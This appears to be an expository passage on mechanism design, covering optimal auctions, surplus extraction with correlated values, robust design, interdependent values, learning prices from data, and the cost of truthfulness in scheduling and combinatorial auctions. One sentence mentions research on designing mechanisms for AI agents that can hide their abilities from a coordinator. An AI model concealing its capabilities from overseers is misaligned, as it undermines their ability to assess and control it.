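A coordinator can sell an item in a way that maximizes welfare without knowing in advance what buyers are likely to pay, but it needs that information to maximize revenue. Suppose there is one buyer, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A second-price auction raises nothing, because there is no second bid. A price of p sells with probability 1 − p, so it raises p(1 − p) on average. This average is highest at p = 1/2, where it is 1/4. At that price, the coordinator keeps the item half the time, even if it has no use for it.

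A second-price auction with two such bidders raises 1/3 on average. Setting a minimum price of 1/2, known as a reserve price, increases this to 5/12, but the item goes unsold one time in four. Adding a third bidder instead of a reserve price increases the average to 1/2.

Myerson's general rule gives each bidder a score, the virtual value

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v),

where F is the distribution of the bidder's value and f is its density, as in the budget test for one buyer and one seller. If φ rises with v, the best auction gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, provided it isn't negative, and charges the lowest value that would still have won. For values between 0 and 1, φ(v) = 2v − 1, which is zero at the reserve price of 1/2.

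When bidders' values have different ranges, the rule favours the bidder with the lower range. Suppose A's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and B's between 0 and 2, so their virtual values are 2v − 1 and 2v − 2. If A's value is 0.8 and B's is 1.2, the virtual values are 0.6 and 0.4. A wins and pays 0.7, although B values the item more. This handicap makes it riskier for B to understate a high value.

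Small errors about the distribution cost little. With one buyer and values between 0 and 1, a price of 0.45 or 0.55 loses only 1% of the best revenue. Large errors cost much more, especially if the price is too high. If the coordinator charges 1/2 because it believes that values run from 0 to 1, the results are:

| True range of values | Revenue at a price of 1/2 | Best price | Revenue at the best price |
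|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0 to 0.6 | 0.083 | 0.30 | 0.150 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.375 | 1.00 | 0.500 |

Myerson points out that such errors hurt only the coordinator's revenue. Whatever reserve price or handicap it chooses, bidders still do best by bidding honestly, and none of them loses by taking part.

### Betting on the other players' reports

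So far, one bidder's value has revealed nothing about another's. If values are correlated, a coordinator that knows the distribution can in theory take the whole gain from the sale. In an example of Myerson's, two bidders each value an item at 10 or 100, with these probabilities:

| | B's value is 10 | B's value is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A's value is 10 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| A's value is 100 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

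Each bidder therefore thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other has the same value. The higher value averages 70, so no auction that people join willingly can raise more than that on average. A second-price auction raises an average of 40.

Suppose the coordinator sells to the highest bidder at that bidder's reported value and breaks ties at random. A bidder with value 100 would then gain by reporting 10. The other bidder's value is 10 one time in three, and the lying bidder wins half of those ties and gains 90 from each win, for an average gain of 15.

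To prevent this, Myerson's auction makes anyone who reports 10 accept a bet. The bidder pays 30 if the other bidder reports 100 and receives 15 if the other reports 10. For an honest bidder, the bet averages (2/3) × 15 − (1/3) × 30 = 0. A bidder who values the item at 100 but reports 10 faces different odds, so the bet averages (1/3) × 15 − (2/3) × 30 = −15, which cancels the gain from lying. The coordinator raises 70 on average, the full value of the item.

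However, it is also an equilibrium for both bidders to claim 10 every time, and the coordinator then loses 20 on every sale. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, show when a coordinator can take everything while keeping honesty a dominant strategy. Their method is to run a second-price auction and add a fee that depends only on the other bidders' reports. In the example, each bidder pays 60 if the other reports 100 and receives 30 if the other reports 10:

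| | Average gain in the auction | Average fee |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder with value 10 | 0 | (1/3) × 60 − (2/3) × 30 = 0 |
| Bidder with value 100 | (1/3) × 90 = 30 | (2/3) × 60 − (1/3) × 30 = 30 |

Bidders can't influence their own fee, so honesty remains a dominant strategy, and the coordinator again raises 70.

With more than two types, if honesty only has to be best on average, the method requires that no type's beliefs about the other players be a weighted average of other types' beliefs. Suppose a middle type's beliefs were halfway between those of a low and a high type. Any bet that was fair to the middle type would then be fair or favourable to at least one of the other two types, so it couldn't deter both from posing as the middle type. According to *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018), almost all distributions meet this condition. *Detectability, Duality, and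 Surplus Extraction* (2019) recounts a similar result by McAfee and Reny for infinitely many types, in which the coordinator can make the players' gains as small as it likes.

### Why the bets are unrealistic

The bets become very large when the correlation is weak. If the two bidders' values match 51% of the time instead of 67%, each bidder must pay about 1,125 when the other reports 100 and receive about 1,080 when the other reports 10, for an item worth at most 100. The bidders would need enough money to cover such losses and would have to be indifferent to risk. They could also collude. In the original example, if both agree to report 10, the coordinator collects 10 and pays out 60.

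The coordinator must also know the bidders' beliefs exactly. If it sets the fees for a 67% chance of matching values and the true chance is 60%, a bidder with value 10 expects to lose 0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 30 = 6, so it refuses to join.

*Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2014) shows that past data can partly replace this knowledge. It assumes that the coordinator has a finite list of possible distributions, each suitable for the Cremer-McLean method, and can see some past combinations of values. The coordinator makes the fees depend on these past values as well as on the current reports. This avoids having to identify the right distribution from the data, which can take a huge number of observations when some distributions are very alike. One past observation is enough if no distribution on the list is a weighted combination of the others, with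 negative weights allowed. Fu and colleagues conclude that the more doubtful assumptions are that bidders know the distribution exactly and that they will accept possible losses.

### Rules that work whatever players believe

The economist Robert Wilson argued that mechanisms should rely as little as possible on such details. Bergemann and Morris (2005) object in *Robust Mechanism Design* that the usual theory "assumes too much common knowledge". They let a player's type include its beliefs about the others as well as its own values, and ask which goals a coordinator can reach whatever those beliefs are.

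Novikov shows that the coordinator can reach its goal under all possible beliefs exactly when it can do so in an ex-post truthful way, meaning that honesty is each player's best choice against every combination of the others' types. The result covers goals that specify a single outcome for each combination of types, and quasilinear settings where the payments needn't balance. If honesty is best against every combination, it is also best on average, whatever probabilities a player gives them. Conversely, a player might be certain that the others have one particular combination of types, and since that could be any combination, honesty must be best against them all.

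When players know their own values, this amounts to requiring dominant strategies (*Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, 2019). The coordinator must therefore give up mechanisms that rely on averages, such as the expected-externality payments that balance the budget. If players must also be willing to join regardless of their beliefs, no player may lose in any case, which rules out the Cremer-McLean fees. In the example with values of 10 and 100, the coordinator could still raise 66⅔ of the possible 70 by charging a fixed price of 100.

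*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends the theory to AI agents whose preferences and abilities the coordinator doesn't know. These agents can hide an ability but can't fake one.

### When one player's information affects another's value

So far, we have assumed that players know what an outcome is worth to them. But what a painting is worth to a bidder may depend on whether it is a forgery, which a rival may know. Economists call such values interdependent. *Fair Division with Interdependent Values* (2023) gives Wilson's example of an auction for land with oil under it, where each bidder has different information about how much oil there is.

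Suppose two bidders receive private signals, and each bidder's value for the item is its own signal plus half the other's. If the signals are 6 and 4, the values are 6 + 2 = 8 and 4 + 3 = 7, so the first bidder should win. Myerson's payment rule charges the winner what the item would be worth to it if its signal were the lowest that would still win. That signal is 4, so the first bidder pays 4 + 2 = 6.

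The auction is then ex-post truthful, because if the second bidder is honest, the first gains from winning exactly when its signal is higher. Honesty isn't a dominant strategy, though. If the second bidder misreported its signal as 5.8, the first would win by reporting honestly and pay 5.8 + 2.9 = 8.70 for an item worth 8.

This works only if a player's signal affects its own value more than the other player's. Suppose each value is the player's own signal plus twice the other's. With signals of 6 and 4, the values are 14 and 16, so the bidder with the lower signal should win. A bidder would then have to lose the item when its signal rose, even though the item had become worth more to it. By Myerson's test, no payments can make bidders report their signals honestly in this case.

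If each player's value is their own signal plus γ times the sum of the others' signals, γ must be below 1. Bergemann and Morris showed in 2009 that, with n players, γ must be below 1/(n − 1) if the coordinator also wants to rule out wrong outcomes whatever the players believe. With three players, γ must be below 1/2.

### When a player knows two things

The coordinator's problem is worse when players have more than one kind of private information. Suppose two firms want an oil field. The oil is worth s to either firm, but only firm 1 has surveyed the field and knows s. Firm 1's equipment adds a to the field's value, and only firm 1 knows a. Firm 2's equipment adds 5, which everyone knows. Firm 1 should therefore get the field exactly when a is above 5.

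| a | s | Value to firm 1 | Value to firm 2 | Who should get the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 7 | Firm 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 11 | Firm 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 9 | 7 | Firm 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 | Firm 2 |

Let d be the extra amount firm 1 pays if it gets the field. In the first two rows, the field is worth 8 to firm 1, yet firm 1 must be willing to take it in one case and leave it in the other. This is possible only if d is exactly 8. By the same reasoning, the last two rows require d to be exactly 9, so no payments work.

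Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu proved in 2001 that this conflict is general. If players' signals are independent and each consists of several numbers, no mechanism based only on reports can in general be both honest and efficient. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) describes this result and a solution Claudio Mezzetti proposed in 2004. In Mezzetti's solution, the coordinator decides who gets what, waits until the players learn what the outcome is worth to them, and only then asks about those values and sets the payments.

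In the example, the coordinator can promise to pay firm 1 whatever the field turns out to be worth to firm 2, if firm 2 gets it. Firm 1 then receives 5 + s if it leaves the field and a + s if it takes it, so it wants the field exactly when a is above 5. This is a Groves payment, except that it uses the other player's actual value. The coordinator can recover the money through a charge that firm 1 can't influence. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) notes that honesty under Mezzetti's scheme is a best choice if the others are honest, but not a dominant strategy.

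One weakness of the scheme is that firm 2's report about the oil affects only firm 1's payment. Firm 2 therefore has no incentive to lie or to be honest, so a small bribe or a grudge would be enough to change its answer. Another is that players may never learn exactly what an outcome was worth to them.

Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues replace the later reports with data. In the oil example, the coordinator would measure how much oil comes out of the ground. If the measurement is right on average and players' values rise linearly with the true amount, honesty is again each player's best choice when the others are honest. For other kinds of values, the gain from lying shrinks towards zero as the data improve. They apply this to online ads, where advertisers may know something about how often people will click. Charging per click works when all advertisers have the same click rate, but advertisers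 can manipulate per-click pricing when their rates differ.

### Learning the distribution from past data

A coordinator that doesn't know how buyers' values are distributed may have records of past values, and even one record helps. If a single buyer's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the coordinator sets the price at one earlier buyer's value, it raises 1/6 on average, two-thirds of the best possible revenue.

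With more data, the coordinator can choose the price that would have raised the most in the past, but that choice can depend on a single buyer who may have been a fluke. Suppose 99 of 100 past buyers valued the item at 1 and one valued it at 150. A price of 150 would have raised 1.50 per buyer, compared with 1 for a price of 1.

*Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization* (Guo, Huang and Zhang, 2019) solves this by lowering the estimated share of buyers who would pay each price. If a share q of m past buyers would have paid a given price, the method lowers that share by about √(q(1 − q)/m), leaving out a logarithmic factor. At a price of 150 the share falls from 1% to almost nothing, while at a price of 1 it stays at 100%, so the coordinator charges 1. With several bidders, the coordinator runs Myerson's auction on the lowered estimates.

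How much data this takes depends on the distribution. Jin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Sample Tradeoffs for Revenue Maximization*, settle the question for one buyer, up to a constant factor. Suppose the coordinator wants at least a share 1 − ε of the best revenue, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the virtual value never falls as the value rises, the number of past values it needs is proportional to

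log(1/δ)/ε³.

If the hazard rate also never falls, as with evenly spread values, ε³ becomes ε^1.5. Cutting the loss from 10% to 1% therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data with ε³ and about 32 times as much with ε^1.5.

The table shows how the amount of data needed grows as ε shrinks. The figures for several bidders come from Guo, Huang and Zhang and leave out logarithmic factors.

| Assumption about values | One buyer, past values | n bidders, past values | One buyer, yes-or-no answers |
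|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate never falls | 1/ε^1.5 | n/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Virtual value never falls | 1/ε³ | n/ε³ | 1/ε³ |
| None | No number is enough | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The last column covers a coordinator that offers prices and sees only whether buyers accept. This coordinator also needs one actual value to start from, or it wouldn't know whether to try prices in cents or in millions.

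The result in the last row is negative because rare buyers can account for most of the revenue. Suppose one buyer in a million values an item at 10 million and the rest value it at 1. A price of 10 million raises 10 per buyer on average and a price of 1 raises only 1, but a thousand past values will almost certainly include no rich buyer. For any amount of data, there is a distribution whose rich buyers are rare and rich enough to cause the same problem.

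Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization*, instead keep the distribution fixed while the amount of data grows. They prove that the revenue from one simple method always approaches the best possible. Given n past values, the method considers only prices up to log n and picks the one that would have raised the most revenue. Without further assumptions, the shortfall from the best possible revenue can shrink arbitrarily slowly. If some finite price is best, the shortfall can shrink almost as fast as 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to about a tenth. If values can only be whole numbers of cents, it can shrink almost exponentially.

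All these results assume that the past values are true. *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2015) warns that if the same bidders come back, they may bid low now to get lower prices later. The coordinator can weaken this motive by using only other bidders' past bids to set each bidder's reserve price.

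## How much is lost when outcomes must be both truthful and computable?

VCG gives a coordinator honest reports and the highest total value, even if the coordinator knows nothing about how likely each type is. But if the coordinator has a goal other than total value, requiring honest reports can rule out good outcomes, even with unlimited computing power. If it does want the highest total value, VCG may still be impractical because there are too many possible outcomes to describe or search.

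Computer scientists measure both losses with an approximation ratio, where 1 is perfect. For time, the ratios below show how many times longer a rule can take, in the worst case, than the earliest possible finish. For welfare, they are the best possible welfare divided by the welfare that a rule guarantees.

### VCG and the earliest finish

Nisan and Ronen's main example in 1999 was a scheduling problem in which a coordinator must divide tasks among m machines with different owners. Only the owner knows how long each task would take on their machine, and that time is the owner's cost. The coordinator wants the last machine to finish as early as possible.

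Suppose ten machines must complete ten tasks. Machine 1 needs 60 minutes for each task, and every other machine needs 61. VCG minimises the total working time, so it gives each task to the fastest machine and pays that machine the second-lowest reported time. Machine 1 gets all ten tasks and works for ten hours. With one task per machine, everything would be done in 61 minutes. VCG takes 9.8 times as long, and the ratio approaches 10 as the difference in speed shrinks.

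With m machines, VCG's schedule takes at most m times as long as the fastest one. If the fastest schedule finishes in T hours, its machines work at most mT hours in total. VCG minimizes total work time, so its total is also at most mT hours, and no single machine can work longer than that.

### Why honesty gets in the way

A coordinator that always chooses the fastest schedule cannot always find payments that make honesty worthwhile, as an example with two machines, A and B, shows. Each of four tasks takes one hour on either machine, so the coordinator gives two to each machine. To keep A honest, A's payment can depend only on B's report and on which tasks A gets.

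Now suppose A's two tasks took it almost no time, and the other two took it slightly more than an hour each. The original pair would take A nearly two hours less than before, and any other set of tasks would save it less time. That pair was already A's best option, so it still is, and a truthful rule must give A exactly that pair. B then works for two hours, although moving one of its tasks to A would finish everything in about one. If the rule divides the four tasks unevenly at the start, similar changes lead to the same factor of 2.

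Nisan and Ronen proved this bound and conjectured that no deterministic truthful rule could guarantee a ratio below m. Over the next two decades, other researchers raised the lower bound from 2 to 3, and then to about √m. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) raised it to m. The proof puts no limit on computing time, so the whole loss comes from requiring truthfulness.

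The loss also depends on machines having a separate private time for each task. If machines differ only in overall speed, each machine's private information is a single number, and a truthful rule can always achieve the earliest possible finish time.

### How the proof reaches m

Christodoulou and colleagues study cases in which only two machines can do each task in a reasonable time. One machine, the root, shares one task with each of the other m − 1 machines. Under a truthful rule, the root gets a shared task if its reported time for that task is below a threshold that depends on the other machine's time.

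Suppose each of the other machines needs one hour for the task it shares with the root. Suppose also that the root's thresholds add up to m − 1 hours, and that the root gets every shared task when its times are all just below the thresholds. The root then works for nearly m − 1 hours, while the others could have finished in one hour by doing one task each. Adding a one-hour task that only the root can do brings the root's work to nearly m hours, but the best schedule still takes one hour.

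The proof therefore needs a root with high enough thresholds. In the simplest case, each threshold is a fixed multiple of the other machine's time. Suppose machine A gets a task it shares with B only if A needs less than half the time B does. Then B gets the task whenever it needs less than twice A's time. The two multiples, 1/2 and 2, average 1.25, and any multiple c and its reciprocal 1/c average at least 1. The thresholds therefore average at least one hour over all pairs of machines, so some machine can serve as the root.

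It is harder to show that the root gets all the tasks at once. Each threshold applies when the root's time for one task changes and the rest stay fixed, so if the root reports long times for several tasks together, the rule might take all of them away. Christodoulou and colleagues give every pair of machines many shared tasks, each of which one of the two machines can do in no time, so the extra tasks don't delay the best schedule. The proof shows that, with enough of these tasks, there is always some set of m − 1 tasks that the root gets all at once.

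### Randomness halves the loss

A coordinator can also use a randomized rule. Such a rule is universally truthful if it picks a deterministic truthful rule at random, without looking at the reports. Honesty is then best even for a player who knows which rule was picked. A randomized rule is truthful in expectation if honesty gives each player the highest average utility, whatever the others report. This weaker condition allows more rules.

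The best random rules exclude any machine that reports more than twice the shortest time, then give the task to each remaining machine with a probability proportional to 1/t², where t is its reported time. For example, a machine that reports one hour gets the task 80% of the time against a machine that reports two. A machine's chance of getting a task never rises when it reports a longer time, so Myerson's payments make reporting its true time each machine's best strategy.

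Whether a rule is truthful in expectation depends only on these probabilities and the average payments, so the coordinator can link the random draws for different tasks. Suppose two machines can each do either of two one-hour tasks. If the coordinator tosses a separate coin for each task, one machine gets both tasks half the time, and the work takes 1.5 hours on average. If it tosses one coin to decide which machine gets which task, each machine is still equally likely to get either task, but the work always takes one hour.

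*Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) links the draws so that a machine's task count is always less than one away from its average. In the ten-machine example, machine 1 averages 1.03 tasks. It gets two tasks about 3% of the time, and otherwise every machine gets exactly one. The average finish time is about 63 minutes, compared with ten hours under VCG.

Li proves that for seven or more machines, this rule's average finish is never later than (m + 1)/2 times the earliest possible, and that no rule that is truthful in expectation can guarantee less. With fewer machines, some of the exact ratios are still unknown:

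| Machines | Best deterministic truthful rule | Best rule that is truthful in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.506 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | between 2.5 and 3 |
| 5 | 5 | between 3 and 3.28 |
| 6 | 6 | between 3.5 and 3.63 |
| m, if at least 7 | m | (m + 1)/2 |

Until 2026, researchers could not rule out a random rule with a ratio below 2, however many machines there were. In September, Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2026) proved in *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* that the ratio of universally truthful rules must grow in proportion to the number of machines, m. In November, with help from generative AI, the same team proved in *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (2026) that the ratio is at least (m + 1)/2 for all rules that are truthful in expectation. Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026) proved the same bound in *Tight Analysis of Randomized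 Truthful Scheduling*.

The lower bound again uses a root that shares one task with each of the other m − 1 machines. Each shared task takes an hour on either machine, and the root also has a one-hour task that only it can do. The best schedule takes one hour. If a shared task were the only task, its two machines would look identical, so a rule that treats machines alike would give it to the root half the time. If the rule did the same with all the tasks present, the root would work for 1 + (m − 1)/2 = (m + 1)/2 hours on average.

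The proofs show that a truthful rule can't gain anything by giving less work to a machine that is involved in every task, called the root. Li explains why for three machines. The truthfulness conditions imply that each other task changes the root's chance of getting a given task by a separate amount, and that these amounts add up. If each added task changed the chance by 0.01 on average, 200 added tasks would change it by 2, which is impossible for a probability. Any nonzero average fails this way with enough tasks, so the average change must be zero. The argument requires the rule's guarantee to hold for any number of tasks.

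Universally truthful rules come close to the same ratio when there are many machines. In the rule by Anastasiadis and colleagues, the coordinator draws a random number in advance for each pair of machine and task, multiplies it by the square of the machine's reported time, and gives the task to the machine with the lowest result. Once the coordinator has drawn the numbers, a machine can never lose a task by reporting a shorter time. The guaranteed ratio is (m + 1)/2 + 2√(m ln m) + 2, which is below VCG's ratio of m only when there are at least 80 machines.

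### Auctions with too many bundles

When the coordinator wants the highest total value, requiring only truthfulness loses nothing, because VCG achieves that goal exactly. But VCG is hard to run. In the sale of 30 telescope nights, a group would need 34 years to report its value for every bundle at one value per second.

A coordinator could instead ask a few well-chosen questions, but Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved in the 2000s that this doesn't help in the worst case. Suppose two groups are dividing the 30 nights, and each values any bundle of more than 15 nights at 1 and any bundle of fewer than 15 at 0. A bundle of exactly 15 is worth 1 if the nights suit the group's project and 0 if they don't. The highest possible total welfare is 2 if some split into 15 and 15 suits both groups, and 1 otherwise.

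There are 155,117,520 ways to choose 15 nights out of 30, and possibly only one of them suits both groups. Nisan and Segal showed that the groups must exchange at least that many yes-or-no answers to be sure of finding the best allocation. This minimum roughly doubles with each extra night.

With more bidders, the loss can be much larger. When bidders may have any values for bundles drawn from k items, no procedure whose communication grows only polynomially in k can guarantee a ratio much better than √k, even if everyone is honest. Finding the best allocation is also NP-hard.

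### VCG payments with an imperfect algorithm

If a coordinator can't find the best allocation and uses a fast algorithm that finds a fairly good one, players can gain by lying even if it still charges VCG payments. In the earlier example with two items, player 1 values the pair at 10, player 2 values the first item at 8, and player 3 values the second at 7. The best allocation gives the items to players 2 and 3. Suppose the coordinator instead goes through the bids from highest to lowest, accepting each one that doesn't conflict with those already accepted.

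If everyone is honest, the algorithm gives the pair to player 1, and player 2 gets nothing. If player 2 instead reports 11, the algorithm accepts player 2's bid and then player 3's. The others get a total of 7, but they would have gotten 10 without player 2, so player 2 pays the difference of 3 for an item worth 8 and gains 5 by lying.

Here the lie also corrects the algorithm's mistake and raises welfare from 10 to 15. But if player 3 values the second item at only 1 and player 2 reports 11, player 2 pays 10 − 1 = 9 for an item worth 8, and welfare falls from 10 to 9. Player 2's best report therefore depends on player 3's report, so player 2 has no dominant strategy.

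### Restricting the range of outcomes

One solution, called a maximal-in-range rule, is to find the exact best outcome within a smaller set. The coordinator fixes a list of allowed allocations before it sees any reports, chooses the best one on the list, and charges VCG payments based on that list. The mechanism is still truthful because the proof for VCG requires only that the coordinator choose the best available option.

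In 2005, Shahar Dobzinski, Nisan and Michael Schapira considered only allocations in which one bidder gets everything or each bidder gets at most one item. For 30 telescope nights, each group reports only 31 numbers, one for each night and one for all 30 together, and the coordinator can quickly find the best of these allocations.

This rule works reasonably well if values are subadditive, meaning that two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. Suppose there are 100 items, and call a bidder large if it gets at least ten items in the best allocation. There are at most ten large bidders. If they hold at least half of the best welfare, one of them holds at least a twentieth, so giving that bidder everything achieves at least as much. Otherwise, the small bidders hold more than half. Each has fewer than ten items, so its best item alone is worth at least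 a tenth of its bundle, and giving each small bidder only that item achieves at least a twentieth of the best welfare. For k items, the best welfare is at most 2√k times what the rule achieves.

The loss can be large. If each of ten bidders values a separate set of ten items at 1 per item, the best welfare is 100, but every allocation on the short list yields at most 10.

### Greedy allocation with threshold prices

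Another solution keeps a simple algorithm but changes the payments. Daniel Lehmann, Liadan O'Callaghan and Yoav Shoham studied bidders who each want one particular bundle. Their algorithm ranks bids by value divided by the square root of the bundle's size, then accepts each bid in turn unless another winner already has one of its items. Each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

In the two-item example, player 1's score is 10/√2 = 7.07, player 2's is 8 and player 3's is 7. The algorithm accepts player 2's bid, which rules out player 1's, and then accepts player 3's. Player 2 pays 7.07, because it would lose to player 1 with a lower bid. Player 3 pays nothing, because it would win with any bid once player 1 is ruled out.

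A higher bid can only move a bidder up the ranking, so the rule satisfies Myerson's monotonicity condition and bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy. Bidders also can't gain by lying about which bundle they want, because asking for more items lowers their score and a smaller bundle is worth nothing to them.

If a coordinator ranks bids by value divided by the square root of the number of items requested, it always gets at least 1/√k of the best possible welfare for k items, or a tenth for 100 items. Doing much better is NP-hard. Simpler rankings can lose about 99% of the welfare with 100 items. If the coordinator ranks bids by total value, a bidder who offers 1.01 for everything beats 100 bidders who each offer 1 for a different item. Ranking by value per item has the opposite problem, because a bidder who offers 1.01 for one item beats one who offers 100 for everything.

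The method works because a single number describes almost everything these bidders know privately. It doesn't carry over to bidders who would accept many different bundles at different prices.

### What algorithms achieve with and without honesty

How much truthfulness costs depends on what values bidders may have. Four common restrictions, from narrowest to broadest, are:

- Gross substitutes: a higher price for one item never reduces demand for another.
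- Submodular: an extra item is worth less to a bidder who already has more.
- XOS: a bidder has several lists of prices for the items and values a bundle by whichever list gives the highest total. For example, a firm might have several possible projects but carry out only one.
- Subadditive: as above, two bundles are never worth more together than apart.

The next table gives the ratios for k items with manageable communication. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025) gives the ratios for bidders who are honest anyway, except the one for gross substitutes. The gross substitutes ratio and the other two columns come from *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026). Ratios that contain k omit constant factors.

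| Values | Best ratio if bidders are honest anyway | Best known deterministic rule that is ex-post truthful | Lowest possible ratio for deterministic DSIC rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 | at least (k/log k)^(1/7) |
| Submodular | between 1.23 and 1.58 | √(k/log k) | at least (k/log k)^(1/7) |
| XOS | 1.58 | √(k/log k) | at least (k/log k)^(1/5) |
| Subadditive | 2 | √(k/log k) | at least (k/log k)^(1/5) |
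| Any values | √k | k/log k | k/log k |

Nobody knows how much of the gap between the first two columns of results is unavoidable. The best known ex-post truthful rules in the lower four rows are all maximal-in-range, and researchers have shown that no rule of that kind can do much better. But for deterministic truthful rules in general, they have proved only small gaps, and only in special cases.

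Randomness helps much more here than in scheduling. For XOS values, a universally truthful rule from 2021 achieves a ratio of about (log log k)². Ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 19 for a million items, compared with about 220 for √(k/log k).

### Why a conversation is hard to protect

When valuations satisfy gross substitutes, the welfare loss depends heavily on how strong the truthfulness requirement is. With manageable communication, an ex-post truthful rule can achieve the best welfare, but Qiu proved in October 2026 that the approximation ratio of any deterministic dominant-strategy incentive-compatible (DSIC) rule must grow without limit as items are added.

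The two requirements differ when players answer questions in turn. If bidders send all their values in one sealed message, VCG makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy, but the message is too long to be practical. The coordinator can reduce communication by asking a series of questions, each chosen based on earlier answers, but then players can react to what others say.

Suppose Alice answers first, and her honest answer is Y. Bob could plan to outbid her on everything if she answers Y and to bid modestly if she answers X, much like the bidder in the rising-price auction who planned to bid up to a million. Alice would then do better to lie and answer X. A rule can be ex-post truthful even if lying is the best response to such a plan, but it can't be DSIC.

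A DSIC rule can protect Alice in only two ways. Either her honest answer guarantees her a good result whatever Bob does next, or Bob commits before he learns what she said. In both cases, the coordinator can make little use of Alice's answer when it questions Bob.

Dobzinski, Shiri Ron and Jan Vondrák turned this observation into a proof method in 2022, and Qiu strengthened it. Qiu shows how to convert a good DSIC rule that uses little communication into a good one-round procedure, in which everyone sends a single short message at the same time. He then constructs auctions in which no such procedure does well.

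In these auctions, each bidder has a very long list of bundles that it may want. Within each group of bidders, only one wants the bundle that matters, but the bidders don't know which bundle it is. If the coordinator could exchange several messages with the bidders, it could name the bundle and ask who wants it. With only one short message from each bidder, it finds the right bidder less than twice as often as it would by guessing.

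When bidders may have any values, the best possible ratio with 2^γ bits of communication is k/γ, up to a constant factor, so halving this ratio requires squaring the amount of communication. GPT-5.6 Pro largely generated the proof for two bidders, and Qiu supplied ideas for extending it to many.

The loss in the result for gross substitutes therefore comes from protecting against players who make threats. A coordinator willing to assume that the other players follow their prescribed strategies can avoid this loss.

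Randomized rules can also avoid much of the loss. For two bidders with submodular values, Qiu gives a universally DSIC rule that achieves at least 61.8% of the best possible welfare, while random allocation alone guarantees only half. The rule allocates some of the items at random. For each remaining item, the bidder who reports the higher value may buy it at the other bidder's reported value. But even with two bidders and gross substitutes, a universally DSIC rule that guaranteed 99.99% would need an unmanageable amount of communication.

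### Matching an algorithm on average

The loss can disappear if the coordinator knows how likely each type is and requires only that honesty be each player's best choice on average (BIC). In 2010, Jason Hartline and Brendan Lucier showed that when each player's type is a single number, any algorithm can be turned into a BIC rule with at least the same average welfare. Their method is called a black-box reduction because it runs the algorithm without knowing how it works.

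Suppose a player's value is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. Averaged over the others' types, the algorithm gives the player an item with these probabilities:

| Player's value | Chance under the algorithm | Chance after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 80% | 65% |
| 3 | 50% | 65% |

The algorithm fails Myerson's test, since a player with value 3 gets the item less often than one with value 2. The coordinator fixes this by replacing every report of 2 or 3 with a random choice between the two before it runs the algorithm. Players with either value then get the item 65% of the time. If the coordinator charges an average of 0.20 to players who report 1 and 1.10 to those who report 2 or 3, no player gains by lying.

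The player's average value from the item rises from 1.10 to 1.15, because the repair makes the player win more often with value 3 and less often with value 2. The other players' average results don't change, since the algorithm still receives reports of 1, 2 and 3 equally often. The coordinator can therefore repair the rule for each player separately.

In 2011, other researchers extended the method to players with many different values. The coordinator draws random types from the known distribution, and the player's actual report competes with them for the results that the algorithm would give to typical players. VCG payments give the player an incentive to report truthfully.

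The reduction preserves average welfare, but not the algorithm's worst-case guarantee. Shuchi Chawla, Nicole Immorlica and Lucier showed in 2012 that no general method of this kind can preserve such guarantees if honesty must be best whatever the others report. The coordinator also needs the right distribution and must run the algorithm many times to estimate the probabilities.

### Knowing the odds helps less with deadlines

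Black-box reductions rely on welfare being the goal. For the earliest finish, a BIC rule can lose time even if the coordinator has unlimited computing power, as Mu'alem (2026) shows in *Gaps and Augmentations in Bayesian Scheduling*. In the example, machine 2 needs two hours for task 1 and hundreds of hours for task 2, so task 2 must go to machine 1. Machine 1 has one of two equally likely types:

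| Machine 1's type | Hours for task 1 | Hours for task 2 | Fastest schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type a | 1 | 0.01 | Machine 1 does both tasks, in 1.01 hours |
| Type b | 0.99 | 2 | Machine 2 does task 1, and the work takes 2 hours |

The fastest schedules take about 1.5 hours on average. To achieve them, the coordinator would have to offer machine 1, for also doing task 1, a payment that type a accepts and type b refuses. No such payment exists, because type a accepts only if the payment is at least 1 and type b refuses only if it is at most 0.99.

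The coordinator must therefore treat both types alike. If machine 1 always does both tasks, the work takes 1.01 or 2.99 hours, depending on the type. If machine 2 always does task 1, the work takes 2 hours. Either way the average is 2 hours, a third longer than the fastest schedules take on average. Mu'alem proves that random BIC rules can't do better in this example in the limit where the small differences shrink to zero. In other cases, a random BIC rule can finish earlier on average than any deterministic one, and the largest possible gap is at least a factor of 8/7.

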